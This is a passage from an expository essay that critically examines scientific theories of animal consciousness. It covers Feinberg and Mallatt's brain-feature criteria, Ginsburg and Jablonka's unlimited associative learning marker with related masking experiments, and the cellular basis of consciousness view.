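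Some proposed features may have little to do with experience. Mallatt and Feinberg (2021), in *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, explain why large brains tend to consist of modules, groups of neurons with many connections inside the group and few to other groups. Long connections use energy, and computer simulations show that a modular arrangement uses the least. But any large brain would benefit from using less energy, whether or not it was conscious.

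### How they arrived at the list

In their early work the features seemed to come "by fiat", as Ellia and Chis-Ciure (2022), in *Consciousness and Complexity*, put it. Feinberg and Mallatt (2019), in *Subjectivity “Demystified”*, later set out the reasoning:

1. Assume that an animal has conscious images if its brain organises information from several senses into detailed maps that come together.
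2. Assume that an animal has good and bad feelings if it can learn complex new behaviour from rewards and punishments, which psychologists call operant learning.
3. Find the animals that meet these conditions. They are the vertebrates, the arthropods and the cephalopods.
4. List the other features that these animals share and that animals with simpler nervous systems lack.

They defend the second assumption by arguing that if an animal reacts to a reward or punishment, and its later behaviour shows that it remembers, "it must have felt" the stimulus. In a related theory, one open-ended kind of learning marks the first conscious animals.

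Few researchers object to including octopuses, but insects are controversial. Feinberg and Mallatt rely mainly on two kinds of evidence:

- **Bees** can learn and remember a complex pattern that marks food. Bumblebees that have just had an unexpected taste of a reward are also more likely to approach an ambiguous cue, as though they were feeling optimistic.
- **Jumping spiders** that have glimpsed their prey from a distance can follow a route to it afterwards, which suggests that they remember where it is.

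They extend the conclusion to all arthropods because all arthropod brains, including those preserved in 520-million-year-old fossils, have the same basic plan. This is the weakest step in the argument, because animals with the same brain plan can differ greatly in what they can do, and bees and jumping spiders are unusually capable.

In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) review research on insect emotion, attention, prediction and sleep. They stress that it is still not formally certain that insects are conscious, and that researchers don't agree even on which brain functions produce consciousness in humans.

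### Why roundworms and amphioxus fall below the line

When roundworms lose a scent trail, they search without a target. Feinberg and Mallatt take this as a sign that the worms have only reflexes, and the case against roundworm consciousness rests on it. A jumping spider, by contrast, keeps going when it can no longer see its prey. The difference is real, but it concerns memory for places rather than feeling.

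Amphioxus matters to the history of consciousness because it is the closest living stand-in for the ancestor of the vertebrates. It is fish-shaped, four to six centimetres long, and has perhaps 20,000 neurons or more in its brain. Parts of this brain resemble early versions of the vertebrate forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain. In young animals, a touch on the snout triggers an escape, and signals from the snout and a single small eye converge in the same region of the brain.

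Feinberg gives two reasons for thinking that amphioxus is not sentient. Its eye is probably too simple to form an image, and it has no hearing, so it lacks the maps that mental images require. It also lacks the brain structures that support emotion and pain in more complex animals.

The first reason applies only to images. Feinberg himself holds that pain, hunger and emotion do not need precise maps, so a nearly blind animal could still have feelings. The second reason is weaker because he thinks insects and octopuses evolved their structures for emotion independently of vertebrates. Amphioxus might have a simpler arrangement that nobody has recognised.

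In 2020 the theory classed animals at this level as unconscious. Feinberg now calls them "presentient" and places them between sensing and sentience. The new term fits their anatomy, but it leaves unclear whether an amphioxus feels a little or nothing.

Feinberg also argues that the behaviour of *E. coli* is no evidence of experience, because the bacterium's chemistry explains everything it does. Some biologists disagree and credit even single cells with feeling. Feinberg's argument is reasonable, since nothing in the run-and-tumble mechanism suggests feeling, but a complete mechanical explanation doesn't show that feeling is absent. As a physicalist, he should expect scientists eventually to explain everything a bee or a person does in the same way.

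### Different brains, one kind of state

Vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods descend from a common ancestor that had no brain. If all three are conscious, consciousness evolved at least three times, in brains that look very different. That would be an example of what philosophers call multiple realisability, in which different physical systems have the same kind of mental state.

Mallatt and Feinberg think only a few brain designs could produce consciousness. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro. A device can pull, push, suck or twist the cork out of a wine bottle, but there are few other ways to remove it. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved similar eyes, each with a single lens. Insects have compound eyes with many lenses, which give a blurrier picture but a wider field of view. All three groups have large brain regions for memory, including the hippocampus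 in vertebrates, the mushroom bodies in arthropods and the vertical lobe in cephalopods.

Birds and mammals provide a similar comparison among vertebrates. The mammalian cortex has six thin layers of neurons, while bird brains have thick bands and clusters of neurons in different places. Yet crows can report what they see, and single neurons in their brains respond in a way that marks conscious perception in humans.

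Different kinds of experience may depend on different brain regions, even in one animal. Feinberg and Mallatt think mammals produce sensory images mainly in the cortex and emotions mainly in deeper regions. They point out that children born with little or no cortex still show strong emotional behaviour. Other researchers think all mammalian experience depends on the cortex.

Jaegwon Kim saw a difficulty for multiple realisability. If pain in insects has a different physical basis from pain in humans, perhaps "pain" covers two different things, and scientists should not expect a single theory of it. Feinberg and Mallatt reply that consciousness is one kind of state, because conscious animals have many features in common and consciousness affects their behaviour in similar ways.

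The reply is weaker than it seems. Mallatt and Feinberg chose the animals because their brains contain sensory maps and they learn from rewards, so the animals were certain to share these features. The two also list valence coding as a shared feature, but acknowledged in 2021 that nobody had looked for valence circuits in cephalopods. Other similarities, such as those between the memory regions, are real discoveries and good evidence that fast-moving animals in complicated surroundings need certain kinds of brain. But natural selection would have produced the same similarities even if none of these animals felt anything, as long as their brains worked the same way.

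By 2024 Feinberg had added a fourth group, the velvet worms, which are soft-bodied relatives of the arthropods. He says they have image-forming eyes and valence circuits but describes no experiment on how they learn. He can't tell whether they evolved consciousness separately, which would make them a fourth origin, or shared it with arthropods from the beginning. He is also unsure whether the first cephalopods were conscious or only the later ancestor of octopuses, squid and cuttlefish.

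### Does consciousness need living matter?

Feinberg thinks that anything conscious probably has to be alive. Everything we know to be sentient is alive, and he expects sentience to depend on the chemistry of its components, as the function of DNA does.

That is a reason to take living matter seriously, but it doesn't show which of its properties are important. Birds and aeroplanes both fly, though they are made of different materials. Feinberg would need to identify something that only living neurons can do and that experience depends on.

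He also offers computers as a counterexample to integrated information theory, claiming that they have enormous amounts of integrated information but no experience. The theory's supporters would reject the example because, as Ellia and Chis-Ciure explain, the theory implies that ordinary computer chips are not conscious, since signals in them travel mostly in one direction between modules. Mallatt is less strict than Feinberg. He told Ellia and Chis-Ciure that a machine as complex as an animal might be conscious if it could combine many senses, find its own energy, survive and reproduce.

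### The claim to have closed the gap

The theory is meant to remove the explanatory gap, which Feinberg now divides into two. One gap concerns the personal nature of experience, or why each experience belongs to a particular subject. The other concerns the character of experience, such as why seeing red feels the way it does and not like hearing a trumpet.

He answers the first by saying that every living organism has its own body, so whatever that body produces belongs to that organism. But a person's digestion also belongs only to that person, and this doesn't make digestion feel like anything.

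His answer to the second is that seeing, hearing and pain depend on different neural pathways, so they could not all feel the same. In 2019 Feinberg and Mallatt added that light, pressure and chemicals have different properties, and an animal would lose useful information if it experienced them all alike. This explains why experiences differ, but not why each one feels the way it does. If red things looked green and green things looked red, the two would still differ, and the animal could still tell ripe fruit from leaves.

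The remaining question is why complex brains produce any experience at all. Feinberg and Mallatt answer it with six features that they find in emergent systems generally:

1. The system has many interacting parts.
2. The whole does things that no part does alone.
3. The parts form a hierarchy of levels.
4. Influences run in both directions between levels.
5. The whole limits what its parts can do, and the parts limit the whole.
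6. Different arrangements can produce the same result.

They conclude that consciousness is ordinary weak emergence on a very large scale, because the brains on their list have all six to an extreme degree.

In their view, an "experiential gap" remains between having an experience and describing one. They agree with Broad that the archangel couldn't learn what ammonia smells like from any amount of chemistry. To know that, he would need a brain that could enter the right state. They don't think this threatens physicalism, because a complete description of a state doesn't put anyone in that state.

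Physicalism is compatible with this gap, but showing that it could be true is much easier than explaining how neurons produce a smell.

### Finding where experience occurs and explaining it

A hurricane has most of the six features, and a living cell has all of them. Strong emergentists can also agree that brains have all six, because they think experience appears in exactly such systems. The features therefore show that the brain is an emergent system, but not that experience follows from its parts. To show that it does, Feinberg and Mallatt would need something like the calculation that derives a moving glider from the rules of Conway's Game of Life.

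Calling the process a huge increase in novelty doesn't supply the missing steps. Ellia and Chis-Ciure point out that the theory gives no mathematical definition of complexity or emergence. So nobody can calculate how much novelty a brain produces or say why that novelty should include feeling as well as better navigation.

The article *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025) notes that even if evidence from behaviour persuades people that insects are conscious, they can still wonder how and why insects have this capacity. Feinberg and Mallatt's list is a reasonable hypothesis about which animals have experiences, and it would remain useful even if it didn't explain how and why they have them.

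The usefulness of Feinberg and Mallatt's list depends on two assumptions that already connect brain functions with experience. In a master's thesis, *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and Neurobiological Naturalism*, Villarreal (2024) argues that they misunderstand the difference between the hard and easy problems, and that this makes their argument circular. The charge of circularity is fair if they use the list to show why maps and learning produce feeling, because they chose the animals by assuming that maps and learning come with feeling. If they only want to know which animals are conscious, the argument isn't circular, but the result is no more certain than the assumptions.

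Blindsight, which Villarreal also discusses, is a way to test the first assumption in people. Patients with severe damage to the primary visual cortex say that they see nothing, but when asked to guess whether something appeared, they are often right. One explanation is that information still travels through an older pathway that includes the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that combines a map of the visual field with maps for hearing and touch. If this explanation is correct and the patients really see nothing, converging maps can guide behaviour without producing a conscious image.

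Feinberg and Mallatt could answer that the patients have faint experiences that they fail to report, or that the map needs the support of an undamaged brain. The second answer is more plausible, and is similar to their 2013 reply to the possible objection that computers also make maps from sensors and are not conscious. According to Ellia and Chis-Ciure, they replied that consciousness requires a "highly specific" kind of map, in a brain whose levels communicate in both directions. This handles the counterexamples, but the explanation now depends mostly on the special organisation, and they still have to explain why it produces experience.

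The second assumption also has a gap. An animal that remembers a punishment must have kept some trace of it, but keeping a trace is not the same as having a feeling. *Insect Consciousness* (2021) contrasts experience with knowledge. Knowledge enables particular kinds of behaviour, and even robots arguably have it, but experience has no such functional definition. If that is right, no kind of learning guarantees feeling by definition, and researchers need other evidence that the two occur together.

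Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021) argue in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* that an animal experiences a stimulus only if its brain is aware of its own processing of that stimulus. They think this awareness requires specialised circuits that predict the processing. An animal could have converging maps and learn from rewards but lack these circuits. Feinberg and Mallatt would call such an animal conscious, but Key and colleagues would not. Further experiments on its maps and learning would not resolve the disagreement, because the two groups start from different assumptions.

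### The best reply

Feinberg and Mallatt can say that everyone who studies animal consciousness has to assume something, since no one can ask a fish what it sees, and that their own assumptions are at least explicit. They also think consciousness has too many causes for a single neat explanation. In 2019 they wrote that their solution does not require them to explain all the mechanisms of experience. In 2021 they added that they do not claim valence neurons explain good and bad feelings, only that these neurons are part of the mechanism.

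These are sensible remarks about an unfinished science, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that no scientific gap remains. They give a more promising reply in the 2019 article, where they write that the qualities of experience lie in the neural states themselves and are not an "additional feature" of them. They seem to be claiming that pain simply is a certain kind of neural activity, in which case nobody has to explain how the activity produces it.

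They would then have to specify an activity that the brains of people, bees and octopuses share, in terms more exact than "complex", "hierarchical" or "reciprocal". The list of features would be a good place to start looking. But the claim that consciousness is this activity would be a hypothesis that physicalists accept because it fits the evidence and gives a simpler account of the world. The comparison with other emergent systems would do little to support it.

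### Possible tests

Feinberg proposes to test the theory with recordings of electrical activity in the brains of lizards, crabs and octopuses. He expects measures of integration to show patterns like those in humans. He also expects integration to rise in sharp steps from simple organisms to sentient animals, whereas he thinks integrated information theory predicts a smooth increase.

In 2022 Ehret and Romand searched published data on other species for electrical signs of awareness seen in people attending to stimuli. They found these signs in rats, mice, macaques, dolphins and crows, but the results for an electric fish, cuttlefish and fruit flies were inconclusive. So far this evidence is strongest for mammals and birds, which most researchers already regard as conscious, and weakest for the invertebrates whose inclusion makes the theory distinctive.

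The proposed boundary would look much more convincing if better recordings showed the same signs in cuttlefish and flies as in people, but not in amphioxus. A sharp step in integration would also be interesting, but a strong emergentist could also welcome it as the point where a psychophysical law begins to apply.

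## Open-ended learning as the mark of the first conscious animals

Feinberg and Mallatt count complex learning as one sign of feeling among several. The neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary biologist Eva Jablonka base their whole theory on it, and think consciousness evolved together with "unlimited associative learning" (UAL). An animal with this ability can keep learning which sights, smells and actions predict others, among far more combinations than it could ever meet. If they are right, biologists can search for the first conscious animals by looking for the first that learned this way.

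### A method from research on the origin of life

Ginsburg and Jablonka took their method from the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti, who wanted to know what the simplest living thing would be like. Biologists disagree on what life is, so Gánti listed eight capacities that most of them would accept as enough for life when they occur together: keeping a boundary, metabolism, stability, storing information, regulating internal conditions, growth, reproduction and death. He then designed a model cell, the "chemoton", in which three linked chemical systems supply all eight. One runs the metabolism, one forms the membrane and one carries information.

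He also wanted a single sign that all eight were present, and chose unlimited heredity, the capacity to produce lineages that vary in open-ended ways, as organisms with DNA do. Heredity of this kind needs something like a cell to maintain it, because a long molecule that copied itself in an open chemical soup would soon fall apart. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, call such a sign a transition marker.

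Viruses look like a counterexample to using open-ended heredity as a marker of life, since they have it but arguably are not alive. Birch and colleagues answer that viruses depend on living hosts, so they could not exist in a world that had never contained life. To serve as a marker, open-ended heredity has to depend on life only where it first evolves.

With a marker, researchers can date and model a transition without agreeing on the nature of what appeared. The method works well for life because hardly anyone doubts that something with all eight of Gánti's capacities is alive. But many philosophers think a creature could have every ability on a list and feel nothing, so the method needs more defence when applied to consciousness.

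### Eight features and four kinds of learning

For consciousness, the list consists of features that most researchers would accept are together enough for experience. The table follows Jablonka and Ginsburg's (2025) version in *Consciousness* and adds Birch and colleagues' reasons for thinking that UAL requires each feature.

| Feature | What it means | Why UAL would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Unity and differentiation | An apple appears as one thing, yet its redness and roundness remain distinct | To learn about whole patterns |
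| Flexible values | The same thing can be good in one situation and bad in another | To learn from reward and punishment |
| Selective attention | The brain amplifies what matters and excludes the rest | To pick a pattern out from its background |
| Intentionality | Brain states represent the world and the body | To store what goes with what |
| Integration over time | Perceptions last and connect with later ones | To learn chains of events |
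| Embodiment and agency | The animal controls its movements flexibly | To learn which actions pay |
| Self–other distinction | The animal separates changes it causes from changes in the world | To avoid mistaking one for the other |
| Global accessibility | Perception, memory, evaluation and action share information | To combine what different senses supply |

In *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* (2016), Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka used a list of seven features and described each as necessary for consciousness. By 2020 they claimed only that the features are sufficient together. Even a panpsychist can accept that, but it leaves open whether animals that lack some of the features are conscious.

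The definition of UAL has changed too, and the latest version has four parts. To illustrate them, suppose a honeybee finds a kind of flower it has never seen before, blue with yellow spots and a lemon smell.

1. It learns that this combination means nectar. Other flowers nearby are blue, or spotted, or smell of lemon, and contain none, so the bee has to learn the whole pattern.
2. One morning a spider is waiting on the flowers. The bee soon avoids them, and returns when the spider has gone. It can change the value of a pattern it has already learned.
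3. On its way the bee flies through a scent of pine, which has gone by the time it drinks. It still learns that pine comes before nectar. Psychologists call learning across such a gap trace conditioning.
4. The bee then finds that a white post comes before the scent of pine, and starts to head for white posts. Something it has already learned now teaches it something new, which is called second-order conditioning.

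An animal can build long chains of associations by repeating the fourth step. Birch and colleagues think the abilities form a natural cluster because they support each other. To compare two patterns, for example, an animal has to keep one in memory while examining the other, and the same memory would help it learn across a gap.

### The proposed brain

Ginsburg and Jablonka's model has units for sensing, moving, evaluating and remembering, with connections in both directions, and a central association unit where their results meet. Bronfman and colleagues describe what happens when such an animal learns. The sensory unit combines colour, shape and smell into one pattern and compares it with what memory leads the animal to expect. The evaluating unit takes account of the body's needs, so water is a strong reward only to a thirsty animal. The association unit then works out the prediction error,

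prediction error = λ − *V*

where λ is the reward received and *V* the reward expected. A bee that expects nothing and finds one unit of nectar has an error of 1, so it strengthens the link between the flower and the reward. Once it expects exactly what it gets, the error is zero and it learns nothing further. The brain also keeps a copy of its commands to the muscles, which lets it discount the changes that its own movements cause.

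This closely resembles the brain-wide broadcasting of global workspace theory. Jablonka and Ginsburg accept the resemblance but think a workspace does not need a mammalian cortex. They suggest that the hub in early vertebrates was the counterpart of the hippocampus, which also stored memories of events. The 2025 test of workspace theory concerned the human prefrontal cortex, so its mixed results are only indirect evidence about their model.

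### Which animals learn in this way

Rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish can learn new compound patterns, learn across a time gap and learn at second order. Honeybees and fruit flies have passed tests of the same three abilities, though the time-gap experiments used smells, and it is hard to be sure a smell has completely gone. Ginsburg and Jablonka conclude that most vertebrates, some arthropods, and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish have unlimited associative learning (UAL).

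Bronfman and colleagues tentatively exclude several other groups. They argue that the sea slug *Aplysia* can only strengthen or weaken connections between stimuli that already trigger reflexes. Nobody has shown that the roundworm *C. elegans* can learn about a combination of stimuli as opposed to its separate parts. Flatworms and segmented worms have shown no sign of UAL either. Snails are harder to place, because some land snails have second-order learning and pond snails have it for simple tastes.

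The philosopher Jonathan Birch's *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* (2019), written before he worked with Ginsburg and Jablonka, identified a serious gap in this evidence. Experimenters had tested the parts of UAL separately but never together. Honeybees learn new compound patterns by sight and second-order associations by smell, but nobody had checked whether they can do second-order learning with new compound patterns. Two simpler mechanisms, one for each sense, might explain both results. Ginsburg and Jablonka accepted this point in a 2020 article with Birch. Their 2025 statement that UAL "has been found in all tested vertebrates" is therefore too strong, unless success on separate tests is enough to show UAL.

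### Learning from pictures that people cannot see

To find out whether UAL requires conscious experience, researchers have to study people, because only people can say whether they saw something. The usual method is backward masking, in which a picture appears for about 30 milliseconds and a second picture immediately replaces it, so that the viewer does not consciously see the first. The experimenter follows one masked picture with a mild electric shock and another with nothing. If people later sweat more in response to the picture that was paired with the shock, they have learned the connection.

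In two experiments, Esteves, Parra and colleagues (1994), in *Nonconscious associative learning*, found that people learned to associate a shock with a masked angry face but not with a masked happy face. Ohman, Esteves and Soares (1995), in *Preparedness and preattentive associative learning*, also found learning with masked pictures of snakes and spiders, but not with masked pictures of flowers or mushrooms.

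Bronfman and colleagues cite such findings in support of their theory. They suggest that the brain already stores a pattern for angry faces, which even a degraded signal can activate, but that it has to assemble a new pattern for something like an unfamiliar flower, which requires conscious experience. But people see happy faces all the time, so the brain should store a pattern for them too, and masked happy faces also failed to produce the effect. The results therefore fit the explanation Ohman and his colleagues preferred, which is that evolution has prepared people to learn quickly about certain dangers.

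Later experiments weaken the contrast between threatening and harmless pictures. In *Fear Conditioning to Subliminal Fear Relevant and Non Fear Relevant Stimuli*, Lipp, Kempnich and colleagues (2014) hid pictures of snakes and wallabies from 30 people by showing a picture to one eye and coloured noise to the other, switching the two every quarter of a second. Half the participants received shocks after the snakes and the rest after the wallabies. Both groups responded to the hidden pictures, as did the 18 people who said they had seen nothing behind the noise.

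There are two reasons for caution. Those 18 people later did slightly better than chance when asked whether a hidden picture showed a snake. Everyone had also seen the pictures openly, with the shocks, before the first hidden trials. Bronfman and colleagues expect hidden pictures to work if people have already learned about them consciously, so this experiment does not count against UAL.

In *Rapid Unconscious Acquisition of Conditioned Fear with Low-Spatial-Frequency but Emotionally Neutral Stimuli*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) avoided the second problem by never showing the stimuli openly. Coloured stripes flickered so fast that people saw a plain patch and could only guess which way the stripes leaned. One direction predicted a shock. With broad stripes, the 28 participants began to respond differently to the two directions within the first four trials, though the difference vanished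 once the shocks stopped. Another 28 people learned nothing from narrow stripes. When the stripes were visible, people learned from both widths.

The unseen stripes were new and harmless, so neither novelty nor harmlessness prevents unconscious learning. This result removes much of the support Bronfman and colleagues drew from the flowers. It does not refute the prediction Birch and colleagues made in 2020, because they expected people to learn about simple unseen stimuli, and the stripes differed only in direction.

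### Testing the harder abilities

Under that prediction, people may still learn something simple about a stimulus they do not experience, but they should be unable to learn about it when it is both new and compound, learn about it across a time gap, use it for second-order learning, or quickly change its value. People with blindsight should show the same pattern for stimuli in the blind part of their visual field. In 2025 Jablonka and Ginsburg still listed the results of the masking and blindsight experiments as predictions.

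The available evidence concerns separate abilities, and some of it is awkward for the theory:

- For new compound stimuli, Birch discusses an experiment by Scott and colleagues in which people apparently learned to connect a spoken name with a picture of a profession, without being aware of either. In *Unconscious learning of likes and dislikes is persistent, resilient, and reconsolidates*, the stimuli were six Japanese characters, which appeared for 50 milliseconds between masks and signalled whether pressing a key would win or lose money. A character is a compound pattern, but with only six of them people might have learned from a single stroke.
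- For time gaps, the experiment in *Rapid Amygdala Responses during Trace Fear Conditioning without Awareness* used masked faces. A first analysis found no sign of learning in people's expectations or in their skin responses, so the positive conclusion depends on later analyses.
- For second-order learning, Birch knew of no experiment that had found it with unseen stimuli, and of none that had looked for it and failed.

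In *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, people learned from masked arrows which choices would pay, but not when a flash drew their attention elsewhere. Selective attention, one of the eight features, can evidently work on things that people do not experience. The theory requires all eight features together, so this result does not contradict it, but it shows that finding one of them is poor evidence of experience.

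In the most relevant recent experiment, reported in *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*, Pavlov, Menger and colleagues (2026) used compound signals. The 81 participants heard the name of an animal or a piece of clothing, then felt a vibration on one hand. For some participants, animals normally went with the left hand and clothes with the right. In half of the 220 main trials, the pairing was reversed, and a loud noise followed 0.8 seconds after the vibration ended. Neither the word nor the vibration alone predicted the noise, so people had to learn the combination and connect it to the noise despite the delay.

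In interviews afterwards, 50 people could describe the rule and 31 could not. Only the first group's brain activity showed signs of learning, such as a slow wave of anticipation before the noise. This fits a link between complex learning and consciousness, but both groups had heard the words and felt the vibrations. They differed in whether they knew the rule, and people who have learned a rule are more likely to be able to state it. The 31 who could not describe the rule show that people can experience every part of a signal without learning from it.

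Much simpler learning may also need awareness. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning*, Mertens and Engelhard (2020) examined 41 studies of whether people can learn to fear a signal without knowing that it predicts something unpleasant. They found methodological problems in 39 of the studies, signs that negative results had gone unpublished, and no convincing evidence that such learning occurs. If simpler learning does need awareness, UAL would still indicate consciousness, but so might simpler conditioning, and the list of conscious animals could become much longer.

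Some simple learning does not need the brain. In experiments, after surgeons cut rats' spinal cords, the rats could still learn to avoid shocks to their legs, although no signal from the legs could reach the brain.

Nobody knows whether the four abilities are linked in humans as the theory requires. Birch and colleagues predict that the abilities will develop together in childhood and that an injury that impairs one will impair the others to some extent. Damage to the hippocampus impairs learning across time gaps in people, rabbits and rats. The next step is to test patients with this damage on new compound patterns, second-order learning and changes of value.

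### Could an animal have UAL and feel nothing?

Suppose future experiments confirm every prediction, and people never show UAL for something they did not experience. It would be reasonable to extend this finding to monkeys and rats, whose brains resemble ours. Extending it to bees is harder, because human brains might work in a way that requires experience for this kind of learning, while insect brains do the same thing in another way.

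Birch and colleagues rely on the eight features to bridge this difference. They argue that UAL requires all eight, and that all eight together are enough for experience. But they write that UAL requires only "some basic form" of each feature, which may be very modest. An animal can separate its own movements from outside events just by subtracting the expected effect of each movement. Researchers might agree that a creature with a rich sense of self and a human kind of workspace must be conscious, but disagree about one with the simplest version of each. Birch and colleagues point out that a more demanding list makes a more convincing case for experience.

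Some researchers reject even the full list. Defenders of higher-order theories think that a mental state is conscious only if the animal also represents that state. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues in *As soon as there was life, there was danger* that circuits in the amygdala learn about threats and control the body's response unconsciously, while the cortex produces the experience of fear. Birch and colleagues reply that nobody has given convincing evidence that consciousness requires this higher-order representation. Their criticism is fair, but the disagreement leaves less consensus than the method needs.

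The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey accepts that animals with UAL have what he calls cognitive consciousness, in which a workspace supports intelligent behaviour. But he thinks feeling evolved later and occurs only in some birds and mammals. Jablonka and Ginsburg answer that UAL already involves the sense of self that Humphrey considers essential. This answer works only if tracking one's own body from a stable point of view comes with feeling, which Humphrey denies.

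Learning programs raise a similar question. Ginsburg and Jablonka give the example of MuZero, which mastered chess, Go and 57 Atari games but which they regard as no more conscious than a washing machine. Birch and colleagues treat such machines as they treat viruses. They argue that conscious animals had to exist before anyone could build the machines, so the machines are not counterexamples to a marker for evolved organisms. But if engineers can produce open-ended learning without the eight features, evolution might have done so too. Ginsburg and Jablonka need evidence that it could not, and the best evidence would be a detailed account of how a bee's brain produces open-ended learning.

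*The search for invertebrate consciousness* proposes the weaker hypothesis that conscious perception makes a cluster of abilities easier without being strictly necessary for any of them. This would be easier to defend, because a few cases of unconscious UAL would only slightly weaken it, as long as people learned faster or more reliably when they were aware of the stimuli. UAL would be one piece of evidence to weigh with others.

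Ginsburg and Jablonka wrote in both 2020 and 2025 that the processes behind UAL "constitute" consciousness, and what this implies about emergence depends on what "constitute" means. If they mean that experience is nothing beyond these processes, then experience is weakly emergent. But Birch and colleagues explain that the word means the processes are building blocks of consciousness and are enough for it in living organisms under the actual laws of nature. A strong emergentist could agree that the processes are enough and add that one of those laws is psychophysical. Jablonka and Ginsburg admit that some gap remains between any description of these processes and experience itself.

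### Animals without the marker

UAL is meant to be a positive marker, which means that its presence is evidence of consciousness but an animal without it may still be conscious. Newborn babies, for example, cannot yet perform all these kinds of learning, but Jablonka and Ginsburg think newborns are conscious because they have inherited the kind of brain that evolved to support UAL. Bronfman and colleagues compare newborns to a cell that has lost its nucleus, which stays alive for a time although it no longer has a working system of heredity.

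This reply covers the young of species that have unlimited associative learning (UAL). It leaves open whether a sea slug feels anything, and Birch and colleagues accept that some animals may have a form of consciousness without ever showing UAL. They say the marker gives a "no later than" date for the origin of consciousness.

Ginsburg and Jablonka do not always keep to this. In 2025 they wrote that before UAL evolved, a tree that fell in the forest made no sound, because nothing could hear it. That is true only if UAL, or something very like it, is necessary for experience. In support of this, Bronfman and colleagues argued that animals with only part of UAL might have feelings, but that evolution would not maintain those feelings unless selection favoured full UAL. They drew an analogy with early cells that died out because their heredity was too limited. However, sea slugs have survived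 with simpler learning, and a faint feeling that helped them avoid injury could have survived too.

### Learning and the Cambrian explosion

Well-preserved fossils of arthropods and early vertebrates suggest that brains capable of unlimited associative learning (UAL) existed by the middle of the Cambrian period. The ancestors of octopuses, squid and cuttlefish acquired UAL about 250 million years later, under pressure from predatory fish. Jablonka and Ginsburg therefore count three origins of consciousness, or two if arthropods and vertebrates inherited UAL from a common ancestor. Some lineages probably lost UAL when their brains became simpler.

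They also think that learning helped cause the Cambrian explosion. An animal that learns can find a new food or place to live within its own lifetime, without a favourable mutation. Predators that learned would have caught more prey, which would have favoured prey that had better defences or learned better themselves. This competition could have produced many new kinds of body in a short time, including in species that could not learn.

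Learning would also have had drawbacks. An animal that has learned to fear a certain vibration will often flee from something harmless, because a false alarm does less harm than an injury. Too many false alarms cause lasting stress. Ginsburg and Jablonka suggest that the first conscious animals suffered especially badly from this stress, and that evolution then favoured ways of forgetting and of limiting the stress response. Birch and colleagues propose to test this by checking whether the genes involved in learning, forgetting and stress changed together.

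They concede that no experiment could show that learning drove the Cambrian explosion. The timing also limits the part consciousness can have played. According to Bronfman and colleagues, simple associative learning probably appeared about 540 million years ago, at the start of the explosion, and unlimited associative learning (UAL) only in the middle Cambrian. If so, their theory implies that learning without conscious experience must have set off the process, and consciousness could only have sped it up.

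### Mental selection

In 2025 Jablonka and Ginsburg argued that consciousness also created a new category of selection, mental selection, in which an animal's perceptions and feelings determine which other organisms survive or reproduce. They place it between ordinary natural selection and artificial selection by human breeders.

Their examples are elaborate signals and disguises. The giant prickly stick insect looks like an ant when young and like crumpled leaves as an adult. Such a detailed disguise could evolve only if predators noticed small flaws and ate the insects that had them. Male peacock spiders wave coloured flaps, raise their legs and vibrate in front of a female, who may eat a suitor that fails to impress her. Even organisms without conscious experience can evolve in response to what animals perceive. Bee orchids resemble female bees because male bees visit the most convincing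 flowers, whereas flowers that rely only on the wind have no colour or scent.

Jablonka and Ginsburg infer that these patterns are signatures of consciousness, which might also reveal conscious life on other planets. The examples show that some animal distinguished between complicated patterns and preferred some to others. They don't show that it felt anything, which is the question UAL was supposed to settle, so the patterns cannot serve as independent evidence for the theory.

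Some of the choices may not require UAL. A male bee could have an inborn attraction to anything shaped and scented like a female, which would favour the same orchids without any learning. Jablonka and Ginsburg answer that learning probably started such preferences and that genes later made them partly innate. To support this, biologists would have to find related species in which young animals still learn the preference. They would also need evidence that the learning involved conscious experience, since an unconscious predator with equally sharp eyes would have eaten the same stick insects.

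## Whether neurons or many cells are needed

On Ginsburg and Jablonka's theory, sea slugs may or may not feel anything, but they do have neurons. Some biologists attribute feeling even to organisms that have no neurons, or only one cell. If these biologists are right, consciousness did not begin with complex multicellular life, though it may have begun with life itself.

### Feeling in every cell

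The psychologist Arthur Reber and the plant biologist František Baluška developed the broadest view of this kind, the cellular basis of consciousness (CBC). Reber, Miller and colleagues hold in *The CBC theory and its entailments* that all living things, and only living things, are conscious. They think even bacteria are self-aware and have perceptions that feel good or bad.

Reber and colleagues first argue for bacterial sentience from what bacteria can do. Bacteria find their way to food, keep short memories and cooperate in colonies, where some cells put themselves at risk to help others. Reber and colleagues find it inconceivable that a collection of "dumb" genetic mechanisms does all this, because each ability would have had to evolve separately. But every organism has many abilities that evolved separately, and a sentient bacterium would need the same receptors and enzymes as an insentient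 one, so sentience would not reduce the number of mechanisms that had to evolve.

Their better argument is the "Emergentist's Dilemma". They ask how birds, if they were the first conscious animals, became conscious when their ancestors were not. They object that biologists who limit consciousness to animals with nervous systems have not identified which ability, found only in neurons, produces feeling. The objection is fair, and it also applies to Feinberg and Mallatt's list of brain features.

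Reber and colleagues admit that they face a dilemma of their own, because on their view the first conscious cells formed from molecules that felt nothing. They suspect that sentience comes from the cell's membrane, receptors and internal skeleton working together. In *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains*, Baluška, Miller and Reber (2021) emphasise that the membrane is excitable and separates the inside of the cell from the outside. Research on the origin of life may well explain how such a cell formed, but that would not explain why it felt anything. The theory moves the unexplained step from the first brains to the first cells without making it smaller. It also adds a problem. *The CBC theory and its entailments* describes a human mind as an aggregation of conscious cells, so its proponents would have to explain how billions of subjects become one.

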